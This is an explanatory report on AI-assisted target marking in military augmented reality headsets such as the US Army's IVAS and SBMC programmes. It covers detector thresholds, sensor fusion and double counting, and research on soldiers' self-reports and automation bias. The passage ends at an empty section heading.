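# Explaining and answering for AI-informed decisions in military augmented reality

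## What do AI-equipped military headsets do, and what would explaining a decision mean?

A military augmented reality (AR) headset adds digital markings, called overlays, to a soldier's live view of the world. An overlay can be a box around a person, a symbol over a building, a label, or a route along the ground. Soldiers already get much of this information from phones, tablets and radios, but a headset places it in their line of sight, on top of what it describes. Artificial intelligence software may detect a figure in a camera image, merge reports from several sensors into one position, or select which items to display.

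Soldiers sometimes have to account for their actions to a commander, an investigator or a court. A soldier who fired partly because of a box on the headset's display may be unable to explain why the box was there or how much it influenced the decision to fire. How serious this is depends on what the headsets do, which is often less than their makers advertise, and on what the questioners want to know.

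### What the soldier sees

Palmer Luckey's company Anduril is building one of the US Army's new headsets. In September 2025 he told reporters that troops and commanders want such a device to show them where enemies and friendly troops are, mark waypoints and safe and unsafe zones, and let them control drones (DefenseScoop, *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command*, 2025).

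Armies call the display of friendly positions blue force tracking. Each soldier's radio reports their position, and the other headsets draw a symbol there so that nobody fires on their own side. However, a soldier may come to read any figure without a symbol as an enemy, when it could be a civilian or a comrade whose radio battery has died.

For navigation, the headset can show a point to walk towards and shade dangerous ground. A patrol that follows the route has accepted someone's estimate of where the mines and machine guns are, so an error could be dangerous even though navigation looks harmless next to target marking. Casualty evacuation would use the same functions to show the wounded soldier's position, a route to them and a helicopter landing point in one view.

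Luckey also wants the headset to replace the handheld controllers that soldiers use to direct drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target). When Anduril and Meta announced their partnership, Anduril promised "intuitive control of autonomous platforms", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025). This function would let soldiers use the headset to send out machines that may carry explosives, as well as to receive information.

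Target marking raises the hardest questions. Aided target recognition (AiTR) is software that detects and marks possible targets for a person to judge, typically by matching patterns in a camera image against patterns it learned from examples. But a marked enemy may not have come from AiTR. Luckey spoke of showing the enemies "that somebody has located". A scout may have watched a man with a rifle for ten minutes and entered his position on a map, software on a drone may have picked out a vehicle, or a camera on the soldier's own helmet may have detected a warm shape behind a hedge. Unless the designers draw them differently, all of these can appear to the soldier as the same red symbol.

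The Army's plans make such mixing likely. It wants the new headset to serve soldiers on foot in units up to the size of a company, usually 100 to 200 people, and to work with the Android Tactical Assault Kit, a map application troops already use on phones. Elbit America, another contractor, advertises data sharing as a main attraction. Hartley (2026), in *ELBIT AMERICA AWARDED U.S. ARMY CONTRACT TO ESTABLISH A NEW CLASS*, promises that the device will share images and threat data across the unit in real time. Soldiers will therefore often look at markings that came from sensors they have never seen and whose operators they cannot question.

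### From IVAS to Soldier Borne Mission Command

The US Army has been trying to build a headset of this kind since 2018. It gave its first programme, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), to Microsoft. The budget was $22 billion, according to *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025), and the headset was modelled on Microsoft's HoloLens glasses. A soldier wore a heads-up display and sensors on the head and a computer on the body.

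In 2022 the Pentagon's testing office tested early versions of the IVAS headset in training scenarios. Soldiers wearing IVAS 1.0 hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, than soldiers with existing equipment. *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* (Nieberg, 2026) recounts this result, along with the headaches, neck strain and motion sickness that wearers reported. The result deserves some weight because it measures what soldiers did with a headset in something like a fight. However, it cannot show whether AI markings help or hurt, because a heavy display that makes people ill would slow anyone down.

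The Army continued with the device and, at the end of 2023, still hoped to field it by 2025 (South, 2023, *Army's mixed reality device nears fielding with final testing in 2024*). By then it was buying in quantity. Almost 10,000 units of versions 1.0 and 1.1 were produced, but the Army has since decided to field none of them. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated the cost at $1.8 billion and found that the programme had yet to deliver any operational capability.

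GAO and the Army disagree about version 1.2, the last version of IVAS. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* concludes that it did not adequately fix the poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet, and that users find it less useful than their old equipment. An Army spokesperson told Nieberg that version 1.2 had sufficiently improved the low-light sensors and reliability, and that the obstacle was the price of producing it at scale. The Army planned an operational assessment that might have settled the matter, but did not carry it out. It has about 400 of these units, which serve as stand-ins for the next headset. Although the Army never fielded IVAS as standard equipment, soldiers have worn these units on the mission at the US-Mexico border.

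GAO lists complaints about weight, comfort and seeing in the dark, but none about whether soldiers could tell where a marking had come from. That question hardly arises if people cannot bear to wear the headset.

In April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of the IVAS contract to Anduril, and it then began again under the name Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). That September, Anduril won a prototype agreement for $159 million, and Rivet, a Washington start-up, won one for up to $196 million. Elbit America won a third in early 2026, worth up to $120.5 million. These amounts are ceilings, and two contract listings, HigherGov's *W91CRB259A001* (2025) for Rivet and HigherGov's *W91CRB269A006* (2026) for Elbit America, show all but about $10 million of each agreement as backlog at the time of the award, which suggests that the Army committed fairly little at the outset.

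The three companies are building different products. Anduril's EagleEye is a family of devices, including a headset that looks much like IVAS. It uses Meta's display technology and Llama AI model, and runs on Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control software. Anduril has moved the battery into the chest plate to reduce strain on the soldier's neck. Rivet is building toughened smart glasses called the Hard Spec. Elbit America is combining cameras that see in several parts of the spectrum with precise positioning in a head-worn display. It has hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to write the software, including features described in its announcement as AI-enabled insights.

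Deliveries have been uneven. As of September 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Anduril, Rivet For IVAS Follow-On*, the first prototypes were due in seven months, around April 2026, with perhaps "hundreds of units" in 2027. In June 2026 Nieberg reported that Anduril had not yet produced an SBMC prototype, although it was showing EagleEye at military conferences. Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, said in an interview for Terrill's (2026) *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* that the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October. Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort* cites an official as saying that Elbit America intended to deliver and test its prototypes during 2026. Luckey expects the first deliveries at scale in 2027, the earliest date that any of the companies has offered in public. Defense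 Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program* reports that a House subcommittee wants GAO to examine how the Army is buying SBMC, to avoid repeating the mistakes of IVAS.

Soldiers today mostly have phones with maps, along with night-vision goggles, some of which can already show data in the eyepiece. SBMC headsets and glasses exist as prototypes, and much of the rest is still an ambition. Marra imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own), which would command the robots and drones. Luckey's list of functions covered what customers want and what Anduril intends to offer, and no published test shows soldiers directing loitering munitions through an SBMC headset in combat.

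The advertising is also a reason for caution. Hartley writes of soldiers who "decide in milliseconds, and act with absolute certainty". A person needs roughly a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and considerably longer to work out whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake. If a decision took milliseconds, no person would have made it in a way that an investigator could ask about. Sensors also can't provide absolute certainty. The vendors are selling speed, and the time saved may be time a soldier would have used to look again.

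### Headsets, command posts and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI often lumps together systems that leave the human in very different positions. A headset like SBMC informs one soldier, who holds the weapon and can often see the marked person directly. Being there gives that soldier a great advantage over everyone else in the chain, but the soldier may have only seconds to act and nobody to consult.

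A command-post decision-support system informs or recommends a choice that staff officers then make, often far from the place concerned. One example is the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network of hardware and software for headquarters and units. In October 2026 the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units, beginning with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Another is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and manage targets. Officers using these systems may have minutes or hours to decide, colleagues who can object, and a lawyer nearby. But they usually cannot see the target except through the sensors that feed the system, so if the sensors mislead them, they have little else to check against.

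An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Someone decides to switch the weapon on in a certain area and for a certain time, without choosing the particular person or vehicle to strike. Any explanation of a human decision therefore has to concern the decision to switch it on.

These differences limit what we can infer about one kind of system from studies of another. An officer who spends twenty minutes at a desk before approving a recommended target and a soldier whose headset shows a red box in an alley both rely on AI, but the officer has time to ask for a second image, while the soldier has a better view. A finding about the officer is therefore at most weak evidence about the soldier, and it may mislead in either direction.

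The same equipment can also move between categories. A soldier who picks out a truck through the headset and sends a loitering munition to hit it has chosen the target, but one who sends the munition to search a valley and strike whatever matches a description has used the headset to activate an autonomous weapon. The drone-commanding agents that Marra envisions could fall into either category, depending on how much the soldier's instruction leaves open. Lattice also underlies both NGC2 and EagleEye, so a position that a headquarters enters could appear as a symbol in a rifleman's view. The rifleman would then see the result of a judgement that someone made under quite different conditions, and the symbol may not indicate this.

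### Explaining a marking, explaining a shot and justifying it

An explanation is an account of what caused an output or a decision. A justification gives reasons showing that a decision was acceptable, given what the person knew at the time. Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision and to bear consequences if it was wrong. People who say "explain yourself" may want any of these, and in ordinary talk the ambiguity is usually harmless. But when software has contributed to a decision, one of the three can be present without the others.

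Suppose a patrol enters a village at dusk. A soldier's headset draws a red box around a figure holding something long at an upstairs window 150 metres away. The soldier shoots the figure, who turns out to be a man carrying a length of pipe. An investigating officer wants to know why the system marked the man, why the soldier fired, and whether firing was acceptable.

The question about the marking is technical, and it could have quite different answers. The detection software may have scored the warm outline of the man and pipe as a probable rifleman, with a score above the threshold an engineer had set two years before. Or the software may have detected nothing, and the box was there because a drone crew had reported a gunman at that window forty minutes earlier and nobody had deleted the report. To find out, the officer needs the stored images, the software version and the message log,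 and probably someone from the company to interpret them. The soldier cannot help, and if the headset kept no record, it may be impossible to find the answer.

The officer has to ask the soldier why he or she fired. The soldier might mention the box, but also the long object, shots from that street ten minutes before, and a sergeant's warning about upper windows. Others in the patrol can confirm some of this. A recording of the display might show that the box appeared 1.4 seconds before the shot, but not that the soldier noticed it. The officer most wants to know whether the soldier would have fired without the box. The soldier's account is the best evidence available, but it is not fully reliable, because even a sincere soldier can be wrong about what they would have done without it.

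Judging whether the shot was acceptable means comparing it with a standard rather than explaining what caused it. The standard comes from international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in armed conflict), the patrol's rules of engagement, and what a reasonable soldier would have done with the same information and the same few seconds. The soldier can offer reasons, but a commander, a military lawyer or ultimately a court decides whether they suffice. Technical facts may also affect that decision. For example, a soldier who relied on a box has a weaker case if trainers had warned the patrol that the boxes were often wrong at dusk.

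Two changes to the story show how independent the answers are. In one version, the man is a real fighter with a rifle slung on his back and both hands raised in surrender. The marking is correct, the engineers can account for every step of it, and the soldier says frankly that the box prompted the shot. Both explanations are complete, but the shot is still unlawful because the law protects a fighter who is surrendering. In another version, the man is holding the pipe again, but he swings it towards the patrol just as firing breaks out nearby. The system has made an error that may never be explained, but the soldier may still have acted reasonably on what could be seen.

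In another version, the soldier was looking at the window and never noticed the box. The engineers could then give a flawless account of the marking, but it would have no bearing on the decision. Investigators might still end up explaining the machine instead of the decision, because they have logs and numbers for the machine and only the soldier's halting recollection of their own reasons.

"Explainable AI" refers to methods meant to let people understand why an AI system produced an output, so it applies most directly to the question about the marking. It can also support a justification, but only if the explanation reaches the soldier before the shot, in a form that a person can take in while looking for cover. If the box had been labeled "reported 40 minutes ago", the soldier would have had a reason to wait, and perhaps no excuse for not waiting. Recovering the same fact from a server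 a week later helps the investigator and may prevent the next mistake, but the soldier did not know it when firing.

The person who can explain the most is not necessarily the one who is accountable. An engineer might be able to reconstruct every step that led the headset to draw the box, yet owe no answer to anyone in the chain of command. A company commander who was two kilometres away may have to answer for sending out a patrol with headsets that perform badly at dusk, despite being unable to explain either the box or the shot. The officials who accepted the headset after limited testing could also be accountable. The soldier who pulled the trigger is the easiest to identify, but is the only one of these people who had no way to find out why the box was there.

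## Why is a decision shaped by an AI display hard to explain afterwards?

The display may show a red box around a figure, but it shows little of the long process that put the box there. Better records could preserve much of the information that the equipment discards. Investigators also depend on the soldier's memory, and better records would help far less with that.

### From the camera to the trigger

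In the earlier hypothetical case, the man with the pipe is at his window, 150 metres from the patrol. If the camera had 640 pixels across a view 40 degrees wide, a standing man would be about 11 pixels tall, and a pipe five centimetres thick would be about a third of a pixel wide. The image would contain almost no information to distinguish a pipe from a rifle, and no later processing could recover it. Unless someone had arranged to store the video, even this image would soon be lost.

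The detector then proposes far more boxes than anyone will see. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. The model gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a set of probabilities for the possible labels. Software then deletes boxes that largely repeat a higher-scoring one, as well as every box that scores below a threshold. In a worked example of face detection in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 raw detections shrink to 2.

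Some of the boxes that a person detector computes and then rejects are correct. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, left a standard detector unchanged and trained a second program to choose again from the boxes the detector had already computed. Their 319 test photographs of crowds contained 7,246 labelled people. The detector's normal output, with a cut-off of 0.4 for a person, found 5,684 of them, and the new selection found 6,004. The new selection found 430 people whom the normal output had missed, but it missed 110 whom the normal output had found. An investigator who has only the final boxes therefore can't tell whether the detector overlooked someone or found them and then discarded the box.

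For a soldier, losing the label probabilities may matter more. If the detector gave 0.46 to "person with rifle" and 0.41 to "person with tool", a display that shows only the leading label would show "person with rifle" and hide the near tie. Andéol and colleagues propose a method that would instead give a set of labels, here perhaps "rifle or tool", that omits the correct one no more often than a chosen error rate. The guarantee depends on the scene resembling the images that engineers used to calibrate the system, and a battlefield may not resemble them.

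The threshold reflects a judgement, hidden from the soldier, about how harmful each kind of error is. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) gives a rule for setting it, which is to accept a detection when the odds that it is real are at least the harm of a false mark divided by the harm of a miss. If engineers treat missing a gunman as nine times worse than marking a civilian, the system should mark any figure with at least a 10% chance of being a gunman. Nine out of ten figures at that threshold would be harmless, and the system would be working as designed. A soldier who takes the box to mean "enemy" has misread it, but nothing on the display would correct the mistake.

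Thresholds are often cruder than this in practice. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports that common evaluations fix them at values such as 0.3 or 0.5. Modern neural networks also tend to give scores that don't match their accuracy, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that the detector is right eight times in ten. Scores can also drift with distance, which makes one threshold too strict for far figures or too lax for near ones. Changes in weather cause further problems. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier tests that unfamiliar conditions hurt a detector at its chosen threshold mainly by making it miss objects. This evidence comes from fire alarms and cars, but military target recognition uses the same general kind of detector.

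A software update can change any of these settings. If the contractor installs a new version on Tuesday, the software may no longer draw a box on Monday's image, and the investigator will need the old version to find out why it drew one.

Detections made elsewhere reach the soldier as messages, which hold much less information than the images behind them. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes an Army experiment in which drones searched an area, detected possible targets and sent them to soldiers' map applications without further human action. The programme's lead said then that the Army had not yet fielded aided target recognition. Such map applications commonly exchange messages in a format called Cursor on Target, which covers what something is, where and when (Esri, *TAK Client*). A sample message from MITRE (2004), a non-profit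 that helped develop the format, has a code for a hostile weapon on the ground, a position with an error of three metres, and a code for how the sender obtained that position. The message goes stale 24 hours after its timestamp, which may suit a gun that its crew seldom moves but not a man at a window, who can leave in seconds. It gives no figure for how likely the object is to be hostile. Senders can add such details, but they help the soldier only if the receiving display shows them.

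Lattice, the Anduril software behind EagleEye, can hold much more information. Anduril's *Entity*, a reference page for developers, lists fields for the time of an object's latest measurement and a track quality score from 0 to 15. It also lists fields for provenance, the record of which sensors, databases and processing steps a piece of information came from. When an operator or a program decides that several tracks are the same object, one "primary" record represents them all.

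Lattice then turns the record into an icon on a map. According to Anduril's *Entities overview*, the object's type determines the picture, while a label such as hostile, suspicious or neutral determines the colour and frame. The type must exactly match an entry on a list. "Possible person" is on the list, but a sender who typed "possible rifleman" would get only a generic icon for something on land. Lattice also deletes most records when they expire, so an investigator may find them gone unless someone has kept a separate log. Anduril's pages describe the map, and a headset might show more or less.

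Finally, the headset has to draw the marking in the right place. If it misjudges the direction of the soldier's head by one degree, the marking moves 2.6 metres at a distance of 150 metres, enough to put a box on the next window. *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019) studied how accurate the placement must be for these tasks. A soldier looking at a misplaced box can't tell whether the detector chose the wrong man or the headset drew the box in the wrong spot.

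Designers could show more than they usually do. *US Army using Augmented Reality overlays in its research*, from Auganix, describes a display that gives a confidence level for each suspected roadside explosive. The Army study *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) used plain markings without any sign of uncertainty, as a first step. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) later added a changing threat estimate above the target box. It is reasonable to leave some information off the display, because nobody under fire can read a database record, but the system could store more than it shows.

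Even with a complete store of data, the algorithm may be secret or too complex for a layperson to follow. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) takes these two obstacles from the computer scientist Ed Felten, and a military detector could easily present both. The last steps, noticing the box and deciding to shoot, happen in the soldier's mind, and even an eye tracker would show only where the soldier looked.

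### One report that looks like two

Missing provenance can make weak evidence look strong at the moment of decision, as well as frustrate an investigator later. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2% of the figures a patrol sees are hostile, and that the detector marks 90% of hostile figures and 5% of all others. Out of 1,000 figures, 20 are hostile, and the detector marks 18 of them. It also marks 49 of the other 980, making 67 marks in all. The chance that a marked figure is hostile is therefore 18/67, or about 27%.

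Harmless people outnumber enemies 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false marks produces more false marks than true ones. This surprises many people, because they expect a detector that catches 90% of enemies to be right about 90% of the time. If the patrol had just taken fire from the building, and 30% of the figures in it were hostile, an identical mark would mean about an 89% chance that the marked figure was hostile.

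Suppose a second symbol appears on the same man, apparently from a drone. If the drone had its own camera and a detector with the same error rates, and the two detectors made mistakes independently, the second symbol would be strong evidence that he is hostile. It would appear on 90% of the 18 hostile figures already marked (16.2) and on 5% of the 49 non-hostile figures already marked (2.45). The chance that a figure with both symbols is hostile would be 16.2/18.65, or about 87%.

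However, the second symbol may come from the same feed as the first, relayed through another system. It would then appear on all 67 marked figures, 18 of whom are hostile, and the chance that a figure with both symbols is hostile would still be 27%. Software that treats the two symbols as independent will report 87%. In an intermediate case, where the second symbol copies the first half the time and is generated independently otherwise, it will appear on 95% of the marked figures who are hostile and 52.5% of those who are not.

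| How the second cue relates to the first | Hostile figures with both marks | Other figures with both marks | Chance that a figure with both marks is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |
| Copies it half the time | 17.1 | 25.7 | 40% |
| Always copies it | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Engineers call this mistake double counting. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), it can arise when two streams of measurements reuse the same map, or when one already incorporates the other. *State Estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two agents pass a single estimate back and forth, each treating it as new information when it returns. Their calculated uncertainty shrinks towards zero although nobody has made a second measurement. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that to combine such reports exactly,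 a system has to track where every piece of information it sends or receives came from. MathWorks' *Introduction to Track-To-Track Fusion* notes that combining raw detections in one place makes fuller use of them than combining finished tracks. Doing so, however, means sending more than a symbol over the network.

Distrusting every repeated report isn't safe either. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth: three if they err independently, about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at 0.6, and one if they are copies. The researchers then told language models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 test cases in which the reports did err independently, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. A soldier who has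 learned to ignore second markings would similarly discard good evidence whenever the drone had made its own observation.

The soldier can't find the mistake by studying the display more closely, because two agreeing symbols look the same in all three rows of the table. To tell the rows apart, the soldier needs to know where each symbol came from or to look at the man separately, which may not help much at dusk and 150 metres. The error can happen even when the fusion software works, because a headset might show both symbols correctly and leave the soldier to count the same evidence twice. Afterwards the soldier would tell the investigator in good faith that two systems had confirmed the target, and the investigator would have no reason to doubt it without tracing both symbols to their source.

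### What the soldier can say afterwards

An investigator who asks a soldier why they fired is relying on the soldier's account of their own reasons, and psychologists have argued about such accounts for half a century. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't report accurately on what influenced them. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

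Nisbett and Wilson review an older experiment that is closer to the case of a headset, because a false reading from a machine changed what people did. In 1967 Valins and Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes, while playing sounds that they believed were their own heartbeats. The beat quickened at slides that announced an electric shock, but never at slides of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought them meaningless. Yet the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were.

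Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their behaviour by asking what would plausibly have caused it, and are right when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible. A red box on a dark window is both, so a soldier who fired because of it would probably say so. But a soldier who decided to fire before the box appeared might also name it, because a box is a plausible reason to shoot. Soldiers would probably not mention subtler influences, such as the brightness of the box or the previous eight boxes having been correct.

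People also sometimes give reasons for choices they didn't make, as experiments on "choice blindness" show. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap straight away only about 13% of the time. Many of the others defended the choice, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared the wording of reasons for real and swapped choices and found very few differences, so an investigator probably couldn't identify invented reasons by how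 they sound.

These studies have drawn serious objections. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal. A shopper may know how the fabric felt without knowing how a stocking's position affects shoppers. The face experiments show that people lose track of *what* they chose, but not that they never knew why they chose it. Most people also probably care more about whom they shoot than about which photograph they chose, so the face results may not carry over to decisions to shoot.

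More recent work has found introspection to be more accurate than earlier work suggested. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in all. The choosers picked between two homes, or two films, 100 times. The options varied in nine features, such as size or traffic noise, and the choosers afterwards rated how much each feature had mattered to them. The average correlation between these ratings and estimates based on their actual choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Leaving out people who had relied on a single feature lowered these figures only slightly. Observers who saw the same choices judged the importance of each feature less accurately, so the choosers probably weren't just inferring it from their own behaviour.

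This result contradicts the general claim that people don't know their own reasons, but its relevance to a shooting is limited. The participants were calm, the features had names, and the questions came soon after 100 similar choices. The participants were also right only about their general pattern. A soldier could know that boxes usually have a strong influence on their decisions and still be wrong about whether a particular box changed a particular decision.

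A soldier in a firefight also has to remember the event under far worse conditions. *Accuracy of Eyewitness Memory for Persons Encountered During Exposure to Highly Intense Stress* (Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of 509 military personnel at a survival school. Each went through two interrogations of about 40 minutes in a mock prison camp, one of which included real physical confrontation. A day after their release, they tried to identify the interrogators. Among those who saw a live line-up, about 62% recognised the interrogator from the milder session, but only about 30% recognised the one who had confronted them. The study is unusually relevant because its subjects were service members under real stress. However, recognising a face differs from recalling what prompted a shot, and stress sometimes strengthens memory for whatever held a person's attention, so the soldier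 may vividly remember the long object in the window but hardly remember the box.

People who review a decision afterwards already know how it turned out, for example that a man thought to be armed was holding a pipe, and this knowledge tends to make the outcome seem more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won judged from the same passage that the chance had been 57%. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a fairly modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

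Hindsight can distort both sides of the interview. The investigator may feel that the pipe was obviously a pipe, and the soldier may now "remember" having had doubts, or insist on having had none. Some of this adjustment is reasonable, because the fact that it was a pipe is evidence about what someone could have seen at the window. But it is hard to use that evidence without assuming the soldier knew things that only came out later. Hindsight also affects some errors more than others. If the man had turned out to have a rifle, investigators might never have examined the same thin grounds for shooting.

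### Is human judgement any less opaque?

These weaknesses in memory and self-report exist without AI. Soldiers fired on poor grounds and misremembered why before they had headsets. Even a soldier using only the naked eye can't explain how a dark shape came to look like a man, and Nisbett and Wilson thought it would be absurd to question people about such processes. A scout who radios in a gunman at an upstairs window is also passing on a conclusion, and the patrol can't inspect the mental process that produced it. An opaque step doesn't by itself make a decision impossible to justify, since military decisions have always included such steps.

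This objection correctly holds that the process was not transparent before AI, but people can question a human source. The patrol can ask the scout how long ago he saw the man, from what distance, and whether he saw a weapon or just something long. His answers may be wrong, but the patrol can weigh them. A bare red symbol provides no such details, although a label with the age and source of the report would answer some of the same questions.

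A flaw in an AI detector also spreads more widely than a flaw in one person's judgment. A scout who mistakes broom handles for rifles endangers the people nearby, and comrades may learn to discount his reports. The same weakness in a detector affects every headset running that version, including those of units that have never heard of the problem.

Shared errors also make it less useful to check a judgement by asking someone else. Suppose four soldiers each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless man for a gunman. If their mistakes are independent, all four will be wrong about six times in a million. Four headsets with the same 5% error rate and the same software, viewing the man from roughly the same place, could all be wrong nearly 5% of the time. People share errors too. A bad briefing can persuade a whole patrol that fighters wear a certain jacket. But soldiers at least differ in eyesight,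 experience and how closely they listened, whereas copies of a program differ only in what their cameras receive.

If the system has stored the image, the software version and the settings, an engineer can run the detector again and normally get the same box. The engineer can then erase the pipe from the image, or raise the threshold, and see whether the box disappears. A scout's judgement can't be retested this way, so a well-kept log could make a marking easier to account for than any human report. Much of the obscurity described above comes from what designers and armies choose to keep and display. Even with a good log, the engineer may establish that a shorter pipe would have produced no box, but can't rerun the soldier's decision to find out whether he would then have held his fire.

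## Do soldiers rely too much on what the AI shows them?

Experimenters can give many people the same task with and without a marking and compare what they do. This can show when a marking is likely to sway people, and roughly how often. Because the results are averages, they can't settle whether the box swayed the soldier who shot the man with the pipe.

Overreliance means relying on a system more than its accuracy in the situation warrants. A soldier can follow a box that turns out to be wrong without overrelying on the system. If a detector is right 95 times in 100 and the soldier can see nothing useful, following it may be the best policy available, even though it will be wrong the other five times. Psychologists use the term automation bias for a tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without enough checking. Shooting a man the system wrongly marked would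 be an error of commission, and overlooking a gunman it didn't mark would be an error of omission. People can also rely too little on a system because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement.

### Where a marking draws the eye

A correct marking can still do harm. A box around one window attracts the soldier's attention, and the soldier may miss a gunman at the next window. Researchers call this attentional tunnelling.

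Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, looked for this over-reliance in an early experiment for the US Army Research Laboratory. Sixteen people, eight of them military, sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on its walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. They searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. For every tank and half of the mines, an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a reticle once the target was in view. One trial in ten also included a nuclear device. The researchers told participants to report it before anything else and gave it extra contrast so that it would stand out.

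The arrows made people much faster at finding mines but more likely to miss the nuclear device, the most important target. People found the device 72% of the time when it appeared with an unmarked soldier and 53% when it appeared with a marked tank. The arrows always pointed at real targets, so misplaced trust can't explain the difference.

Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation than tunnelling. Each trial ended when the participant reported a target, so someone who found the tank quickly had less time to find the device. A patrol can keep searching after it finds one gunman, although it will then have other tasks too. Tanks and soldiers also look different, whether or not an arrow points at them. Later evidence is mixed. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, again found that cues greatly improved searching, but found only a trend towards missing an important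 uncued target.

The US Army has tested box markings on its own soldiers. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* analyses the choices of 40 active-duty soldiers, all men and mostly in their early twenties. Each wore a virtual reality headset and guarded a checkpoint on a street. A figure in uniform walked towards him from 50 or 100 metres away, and he had to decide from the camouflage alone whether to shoot the figure or let him pass. The researchers had designed a friendly pattern and an enemy one, and blended the two so that some uniforms were pure, some were 65% one pattern, and some were 51%. About ten civilians were in view at any time. The soldier also had to report if a civilian appeared at a nearby window, which tested his wider awareness.

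Every soldier completed 24 trials with a yellow bounding box around the approaching figure, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no marking. In the two marked conditions, each civilian also had a one-in-three chance of being falsely marked, so three or four marked civilians were usually in view.

The markings made little measurable difference. Soldiers misjudged 6.6% of the pure patterns, 12.2% of the 65% blends and half of the 51% blends, and their error rate did not clearly depend on which display they had. They did not look at the approaching figure any sooner when it had a marking. They reported 87.5% of the civilians at the windows, and markings did not generally lower that rate. With the bounding box, they let the figure come slightly closer before deciding, to about 25 metres instead of nearly 28. The soft glow frustrated them and may have reduced their awareness somewhat. With the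 glow, they reported 81% of the window civilians who appeared while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, compared with 90% of those who appeared on a timer.

The experiment tested whether target recognition markings distract soldiers, so this result does not show whether soldiers believe the markings or rely on them too much. The markings surrounded friendly and enemy soldiers alike, so they offered no advice on whether a figure was friend or foe, which was the decision the researchers scored. False markings could not cause a recorded wrongful shooting either, because the two triggers were only for classifying the figure in uniform, and the soldier had instructions to ignore marked civilians.

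Even as a test of distraction, the experiment was fairly easy, as the researchers acknowledge. The figure always came from one of four places. The civilian at the window moved about and appeared in most trials, so soldiers could learn to expect one. Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, found their effect with a rare target. The soldiers may also have learned to disregard the display because they saw so many false markings.

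Without any advice, the soldiers mistook friends for enemies 31% of the time and enemies for friends 15% of the time, so when in doubt they leaned towards shooting. A red box labelled "hostile" might make them lean further. The later Army design by Gardony, Whitig and Okano puts a threat estimate above the box. Soldiers could believe that estimate too readily, so the design is closer to the test that a headset like SBMC needs.

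### When the marking is wrong

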